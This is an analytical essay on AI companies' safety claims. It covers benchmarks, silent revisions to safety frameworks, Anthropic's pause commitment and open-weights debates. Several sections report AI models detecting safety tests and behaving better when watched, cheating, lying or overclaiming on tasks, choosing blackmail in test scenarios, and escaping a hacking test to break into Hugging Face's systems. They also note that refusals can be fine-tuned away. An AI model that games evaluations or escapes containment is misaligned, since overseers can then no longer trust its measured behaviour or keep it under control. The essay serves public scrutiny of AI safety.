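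The correlations that Ren and colleagues advise publishing should be based on many models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found what looked like a trade-off between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and scoring well on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

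In another test, more able models tended to show less restraint in invented scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between ability and restraint was −0.44. This is in line with the 2024 result for sycophancy, and makes it hard to believe that models simply become safer as they become more able.

Some newer work is more encouraging about deliberate safety training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that gains in ability and gains in safety are only partly correlated, and that fine-tuning aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater ability alone would predict. Ren and colleagues ask for this sort of progress, and a developer that has achieved it can show it by publishing both ability and safety scores.

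Publishing both safety and ability scores would also expose an easy way to look safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful questions, although recent work has begun to count helpfulness as well. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on refusal, and a model that produces nonsense after bad fine-tuning might too. Readers could see from the ability scores that neither model is much use.

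*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it, which is closer to the actual danger than a test of the model's knowledge. A model could know a great deal about weapons and still be no help to a novice in a laboratory. Such studies need human participants, so they will probably remain much rarer than benchmarks that a developer can run overnight.

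### Models that recognise the test

A benchmark score is informative only if the model behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses this problem and sets out the strengths and limits of the company's fixed tests, its monitoring of models in training and use, and its audits designed to provoke misbehaviour. According to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that notices may give the answers that evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

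Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of situations of a certain kind. It recognises 60 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4 × 20 = 8 per cent. The next version misbehaves just as often in ordinary use but recognises 90 per cent of the tests, so its measured rate is 0.1 × 20 = 2 per cent. The developer can then use accurate figures to claim that it has cut misbehaviour by three quarters.

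This could happen without anyone planning it. In a post on its alignment research blog, OpenAI reports that its o3 and later models reasoned more about their situation as training went on, even though the training was meant to improve their abilities. It adds that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If so, ordinary progress could raise a safety score in a second way, because a more able model may be better at recognizing that it is being tested.

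Chinese models have the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported in June that the research lab Neo Research had found test awareness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

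A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows how large the effect might be. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

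peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, "very tentative", and the comparison covers only one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect. The post's other observations are just as relevant to published scores. On a whole benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Outside the traps, however, peralice found that Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If that is right, a reader who compared the two benchmark scores would think Fable 5.2 three times as honest, when it may mainly be better at recognising traps.

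But recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

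Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the true purpose of the test and telling them a false one moved scores substantially in opposite directions. peralice's single line may have had such an effect because it said the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour, which gave away part of the purpose. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may just react differently from the models Hsu and Arnesen studied.

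OpenAI published Hsu and Arnesen's study and has an interest in finding that its models behave better with customers than in tests. Outsiders can't easily check the result because they don't have the records of real use. Still, the experiment with stated purposes gives a plausible reason for the gap. If the finding is correct, some published safety scores make models look worse than they are, and a developer can't correct a score for test awareness simply by lowering it.

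Developers could at least publish what they know about the problem. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Needham and colleagues, who also found that models can spot tests, want future testing to measure this awareness separately. A developer could state how often a model mentioned being in a test and how its behaviour differed when it did. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. If a company has measured such a gap and found that its model behaves worse with customers, advertising the test score alone is safety washing, even if every figure it publishes is correct.

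## Do AI companies keep the safety commitments they publish?

AI developers make promises about future models, for example that they will test each new model for dangerous abilities or hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. Many of these promises appear in their safety frameworks. Outsiders can rarely watch a company carry out its promises, but anyone can read the framework and check whether a promise is still there.

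A company can break a safety commitment, or rewrite it so that the original promise no longer applies. Rewriting is often reasonable, because nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for every model of 2026. But someone who reads only the newest version of a framework has to rely on the company's own account of what changed. A silent revision is a material change to a commitment that this account doesn't identify.

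### Counting silent revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens. For twelve developers, Zhu gathered every version of their safety frameworks that could still be found. Seven of them had at least two labelled versions to compare: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

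For each commitment in the older version, Zhu checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the newer one, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

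Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so readers learn that the timing changed but not that the discussions may be half as frequent. Zhu counted all other changes as silent.

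This gives two rates, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. It announces three, partly announces four and does not announce the other three. The strict rate counts the partly announced changes as unannounced, so it is (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 70 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the three that were not announced at all, so it is 3 ÷ 10 = 30 per cent.

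### What the companies left out

In eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. These pairs contained 392 material changes.

| How the company treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

The strict rate was therefore 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account, so Zhu left its 88 material changes out of both rates. Under this method, a company can avoid a bad score by explaining nothing. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 per cent and the lenient rate to about 43 per cent.

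Some of the unannounced changes matter. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI development accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rates. In the next version, DeepMind dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while its announcement described such definitions as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In its next version, OpenAI kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and it did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

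Meta's retreat looks bigger than either of these. For models with a "high" risk, it replaced the rule "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated this in its changelog, so Zhu counted the change as announced. A company with a low silent revision rate is therefore candid about its changes, but may still have weakened its framework a great deal.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. If they are included, the share falls to slightly less than half. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, since a company could add five trivial commitments and remove one vital one.

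Companies were also vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings, though they mentioned the two about equally often. By the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just want to promote the new parts of a framework. This is plausible, as someone who has spent months designing a new kind of safety report will naturally want to describe it.

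The format and length of a company's account made little difference to the share of changes left silent. By the strict standard, prose announcements left 70 per cent of changes silent and itemised changelogs left 61 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance with only eight pairs. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework ran to more than 14,000 words and left 67 per cent silent by the same standard. DeepMind explained a smaller revision in 358 words and had the lowest rate of all, 48 per cent.

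A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, solves most of the problem of undisclosed changes. Anthropic is the only one of the seven companies that publishes redlines. Zhu traced one of its redlined revisions and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but the changelog and version history did not disclose two of them by the strict standard. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. Zhu therefore recommends that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice requires this yet.

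### How far to trust the figures

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and most of the checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. Using Anthropic's model to judge Anthropic's framework is awkward, although the company's strict rate, about 62 per cent across its two coded revisions, was close to the average. A second person could do a lot to settle these worries using the published data.

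The checks changed the lenient rate much more than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, mostly because many "silent" changes turned out to be partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 per cent, against Zhu's 58.

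The rate also depends on how one counts changes. If a company describes a change to a whole section and Zhu divides that section into ten commitments, one vague sentence can count as ten unannounced changes. Counting by section instead gives a strict rate of 49 per cent and a lenient rate of 20 per cent. A reader who relies on companies' own accounts will probably miss the substance of about half to two-thirds of what changed. Nobody knows whether this is unusual, because Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries.

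Zhu's study also can't show whether companies do what their frameworks promise. For that, one has to look at particular promises.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Alignment researchers can't do much with large models without computing power, and a percentage seems like something outsiders could eventually check.

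The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never delivered the promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips even though its total never came close to 20 per cent. OODA Loop summarises a similar account from a member of the team, who said the refusals had stopped the team from doing its work. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

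OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment, but it has some possible defences. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent a year. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent falls short of both, unless it was measured against a much larger total than OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI might also argue that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts, or that the four years don't end until mid-2027.

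Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have left OpenAI unhappy. But their accounts agree, and OpenAI could answer them by publishing how much computing power it gave to alignment research, so it probably broke its promise. If its leaders were turning down requests for computing power while the pledge stood, they also knew the public had a false impression of how much the company was giving to safety. That would make the pledge a clearer case of safety washing than most, because the claim was specific and the company had the figures.

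### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the central promise of the first version was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The wording has changed several times. The older passages below come from Zhu's comparison of the versions, and the newest from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

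| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic couldn't introduce immediately |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "Pause training" if a model in training matched one that required stronger security, until that security was in place |
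| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay development and deployment only in certain situations, which depend on what competitors are doing |

Zhu treats the October 2024 change as a leading example of silent weakening, because a commitment to pause became a commitment to act promptly. Anthropic's changelog, by contrast, described version 2.0 as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Both accounts are partly right. The general promise to pause did weaken, since two executives could now approve temporary measures instead, but the May 2025 version still explicitly promised to pause training in some circumstances.

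Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the most demanding safety standards in the industry's list. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," it wrote. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year, in two situations:

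- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

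Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with its rivals and one of them is careless. This may well be the most likely situation, and the one in which a pause would harm Anthropic the most.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found the danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act and had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably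 require help from national security agencies.

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

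Anthropic also added new duties. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and have an outside expert review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. It will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, although it says the goals are "not hard commitments".

Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

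Saying that Anthropic broke its promise to pause is probably too strong. By Anthropic's account, it introduced the safeguards its policy required in May 2025, and it changed the rule before its models reached the levels at which it expected to fail to comply. A company that withdraws a promise before it falls due has not broken it in the way OpenAI apparently broke its pledge. But people may have relied on Anthropic's promise. An engineer who turned down other jobs in 2024 because of it would have a fair complaint, even though Anthropic always described the policy as a living document.

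### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers also led the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, although it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

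The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories "a rare coalition", which is fair. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, several campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Some, such as Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who now runs another AI company, may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, but most of the philosophy and mathematics professors on the list presumably don't.

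According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center cited Anthropic's February decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause as evidence that the company had weakened its policy. Anthropic explained that decision at length on the day, and Zhu codes it as announced, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The word suits some of the other changes in version 3.0 better. Of that revision's 86 material changes, 58 were silent by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of worrying capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention the removal in its account of the revision. Anthropic lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 3.0, its largest revision.

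The statement's conclusion goes further than this evidence. A company can weaken its promises and still take more care than its rivals, and the signatories don't say what a safe AI company would have to do. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that Anthropic's reputation for safety partly rests on commitments it no longer makes.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

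In November, the closest thing to a reply came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the company's stock market debut. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. NPR reports these remarks as an answer to worries about commercial pressure and doesn't connect them with the statement.

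Amodei's promise is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February. Amodei set no conditions about competitors, but Anthropic wrote in the policy that it could not unilaterally commit to the standards it thinks necessary for keeping catastrophic risk low. If Amodei meant the new promise literally, Anthropic should put it in the policy. If the February wording still describes what Anthropic will do, Amodei told investors and the public that the company had a firmer commitment than it has, and that would be a better example of safety washing than the February decision.

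### Adapting a rule or abandoning it

Suppose the operator of a toll bridge promises to close it whenever the wind exceeds 60 miles an hour. If engineers discover that the bridge is safe in winds of up to 80, and the operator raises the limit for that reason, it has adapted its rule to new knowledge, and drivers are still as safe as it promised. If the operator raises the limit because it loses tolls whenever the bridge closes, it has abandoned the promise. It knew from the start that closing the bridge would lose tolls, and the promise had value only because the operator had agreed to accept that loss.

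Some of Anthropic's earlier changes look like adjustments based on how its rules worked in practice. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations. A critic might still prefer the old interval. Changes like this presumably account for some of the weakenings in Zhu's figures.

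The February decision resembles a harder case. Suppose the bridge operator says that closing the bridge sends drivers onto an even more dangerous mountain road. If this is true, the operator should change the rule, however much it profits. But because it profits, it should produce some evidence about traffic on the mountain road and explain why it didn't think of the road when it made the promise.

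Anthropic has a partial answer to the last point. It says that in 2023 it hoped governments and other companies would be ready to coordinate by the time the strictest rules applied, but that by 2026 this looked much less likely. This is new information relevant to whether pausing alone would do any good. The other two reasons are weaker. If Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has a reason to be more careful, and it says it did apply the safeguards in such cases. And if nobody can yet build the safeguards that a very dangerous model needs, the original promise clearly required Anthropic to wait.

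So the decision depends mainly on the claim that the world would be less safe if Anthropic paused alone. Anthropic argues for this but offers little evidence. Its customers might move to a less careful company, but a pause by a leading developer might also alarm governments enough to make them act. Reasonable people can disagree about which is more likely, but Anthropic had a large financial interest in concluding that it shouldn't pause alone.

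Other companies have adopted similar exceptions. Zhu notes that OpenAI can now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and that DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already created. Each exception is defensible on its own, since a company's restraint does less good if the danger exists anyway. But together they could allow all three companies to relax their safeguards because of one careless developer. Anthropic warned of a similar outcome when it wrote that the least careful developers would set the pace.

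The timing of the February decision counts in Anthropic's favour. By its own account, Anthropic changed the rule before the rule blocked any particular model, which gave critics time to object. A change made the week before a delayed launch would have been much more suspicious. Anthropic also set out in advance the conditions under which it would still delay, so outsiders can hold it to them.

But Anthropic will mostly judge for itself whether those conditions apply, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions on most of its risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, could in principle restrain them because it can appoint four of the company's seven directors, according to NPR. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Each co-founder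 holds shares worth more than $20 billion, which would give them a strong financial reason to conclude that Anthropic has no significant lead, even if it has one.

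## When is danger a sound reason to keep a model closed, and when is it publicity?

Anthropic's financial interest in not pausing makes its judgement about pausing harder to trust, and the same problem arises when a company decides whether to release a model's weights. The company may keep them private and say it is protecting the public when it is mainly protecting its sales, or release them and say that openness makes AI safer despite having done little to stop people misusing the model. Neither claim is washing by itself, because some models may be too dangerous to release and openness may help safety research.

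### The argument for withholding weights

The argument for keeping a model's weights private has four premises:

1. The model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. Releasing the weights would add to what people can already do.
3. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. The developer can't undo the release.

Developers can support the claim of a dangerous ability with tests. In its safety report on Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards were added. A specific finding like this is much better evidence than a general remark that AI is powerful. The evidence on hacking is less clear. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a review of the debate by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the public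 evidence incomplete. It considers the case for withholding weights much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at attacking computer systems.

A dangerous ability alone doesn't justify keeping a model closed, because people may already have access to that ability elsewhere. If anyone can download a dozen models that write convincing scam emails, releasing one more changes little. A company's reason for keeping its model closed can also disappear when others release theirs. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a company could hardly claim that releasing a weaker model would give the public a new ability, unless that model was unusually good at something specific. Mishcon de Reya adds that withholding weights does little to stop attackers who can afford to train their own model or can steal someone else's.

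The premise about safeguards is strong for current models. A company that runs a model on its own machines can screen requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave these protections out. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but more fine-tuning can reverse it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Developers may eventually find more durable protections, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it.

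Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restricting open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". But irreversibility is a better reason to wait than to refuse forever, because a company that waits can still release the weights later. Mishcon de Reya thinks keeping weights closed may only delay the long-term outcome, not change it. The delay is worthwhile if somebody uses it, for instance to fix the software flaws that a new model can find.

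### Why danger doesn't excuse silence about training data

Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify withholding a description of the training data. A description can't help a novice make a weapon in the way that a model might, and it has no safeguards to remove. A developer can't take back a published description any more than a published model, but that matters only if publishing the description does harm.

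A very detailed description of the training data might help someone build a dangerous model of their own, although they would still need the data and the computing power. That is a reason to omit a particular detail, such as which virology papers the developer used, and to disclose the omission. It doesn't explain why a company would say only that it used "publicly available data".

Companies may also be vague to hide their methods from competitors or avoid lawsuits. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic settled a copyright case over pirated books for $1.5 billion. A detailed description can also support a safety claim. If a developer says it kept weapons research out of the training data, outsiders need to know how it filtered the data to judge whether the filtering is likely to have worked.

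### GPT-2

OpenAI faced this decision in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a text fluently for several paragraphs. OpenAI said it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version instead, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

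The danger was plausible in February, because the public had no text generator as good. It became a weaker reason for secrecy in August, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This doesn't show that the delay was pointless, because misuse can be hard to detect and people had only the smaller versions for most of the year. But anyone can now download far more capable models, and the fears about GPT-2 itself look exaggerated.

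OpenAI's behaviour still fits its stated reason quite well. It named the harms it feared, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It gave outside researchers access so they could study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. It withheld the training dataset but explained that it had collected web pages linked from well-received Reddit posts, and it listed the most common websites. The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, but that doesn't show that its concern was insincere.

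### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over open weights grew much more heated after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as a Chinese model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. Reports suggested US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the industry letter opposing restrictions. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Google and OpenAI, which joined a little later. Anthropic was the only leading developer of closed models that didn't sign.

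*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open models increase competition and save customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that openness helps safety, because outsiders can examine open models for weaknesses, while closed models can fail in ways nobody outside can detect. It adds that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'.

Amodei replied three days later in a statement from Anthropic. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He said his greatest fear was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States, and his second was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He asked the government to keep powerful chips out of China, crack down on industrial-scale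 distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

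Critics replied that these proposals would also protect Anthropic's business. One, quoted in The Next Web, said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Techdirt (2026) argued that a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety", because tests would catch a dangerous model however its developer had made it. That is a good objection if the aim is to prevent misuse, but Amodei offered the crackdown mainly as a way to stop authoritarian governments from catching up, and testing models before release wouldn't do that.

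Mishcon de Reya makes the criticism more carefully. Anthropic sells its models to the US government, so its argument must be that powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong state's hands. The firm says this may be correct as American policy but "is not a safety argument". That view of safety seems too narrow, since people have good reason to fear AI-assisted repression. Still, people who make a proposal in the name of safety should say which of these dangers it addresses.

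Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a different objection to the proposal for compulsory tests. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, worries that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules to keep out smaller ones. Anthropic's statement supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but says AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

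Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden it. According to Axios, it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic's proposal would stop it from selling powerful chips to China. Together AI and Fireworks AI earn money by hosting open models. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models, but they risked little by signing because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release anything.

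### Openness as an excuse for weak safeguards

Techdirt supports the letter's safety argument by pointing to open source software, where publishing code has led people to find and fix flaws faster. Outsiders may well find weaknesses in open models faster too, but the developer can fix them only for users who choose to install a safer version. People who run web servers want to install security fixes because the flaws put their own servers at risk, whereas someone using a model to plan an attack wants the flaw to stay.

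The letter's argument about defenders is stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. Mishcon de Reya points out that closed weights didn't prevent the attack, and that the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed.

A developer that releases a model's weights should explain how dangerous the model is after someone has fine-tuned its refusals away. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, the large model whose licence limits some hosting companies, doesn't address this, even though it invites developers to fine-tune the model. Meta had found the risk of the original Muse Spark acceptable for use inside its own assistant, where it controls the protections. For the open release, Meta says it gave the model additional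 safety training, found "strong safeguards" and met the thresholds in its framework. These facts are relevant, but if Meta tested only the version it uploaded, the results would be weak evidence about the versions that a malicious user would build.

### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model whose weights it kept private. Alexandr Wang said Meta will usually keep its strongest models closed "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, 2026).

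Wang may have mentioned "capabilities" because he thinks more capable models are more dangerous, or because Meta wants to keep its best technology from competitors. The second reason would be unsurprising. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), customers can use the model through Meta's paid coding tool and its API. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says subscriptions to Meta's personal agent, which Muse Wonder will soon power, could help turn its heavy spending on AI into revenue.

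However, Meta's safety reason predates this launch. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

Zuckerberg's more recent remarks are harder to reconcile with the decision. About five weeks before the Muse Spark Open release, he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Constantin treats this remark as close to the opposite of Wang's policy. That may be unfair, because Zuckerberg could have meant models that nobody outside the company can use, and customers can use Muse Wonder. But The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he said in the same interview that he worried more about a few labs controlling AI than about wide access, and Meta still controls Muse Wonder when it sells subscriptions to it.

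### Do warnings of danger work as advertising?

A supplier that warns that AI is dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. Customers who believe the warning may pay more for a supplier with a reputation for care. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. Techdirt says that Anthropic often seems to treat "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy.

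Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, goes further in an interview for *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). He said that the technology had plateaued and that talk of doom merely propped up the companies' valuations before they sold shares to the public. Domyn sells a competing product, as VandeHei notes, so Sharka has a commercial reason to make the accusation, just as OpenAI and Anthropic may have one to exaggerate the danger.

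Sharka's evidence is poor. AI has not plateaued, and his description of models as "digital books" that do what people tell them is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears come from private tests and models that Sharka has never seen. This may be true, but the public would have to trust evidence that only the companies have.

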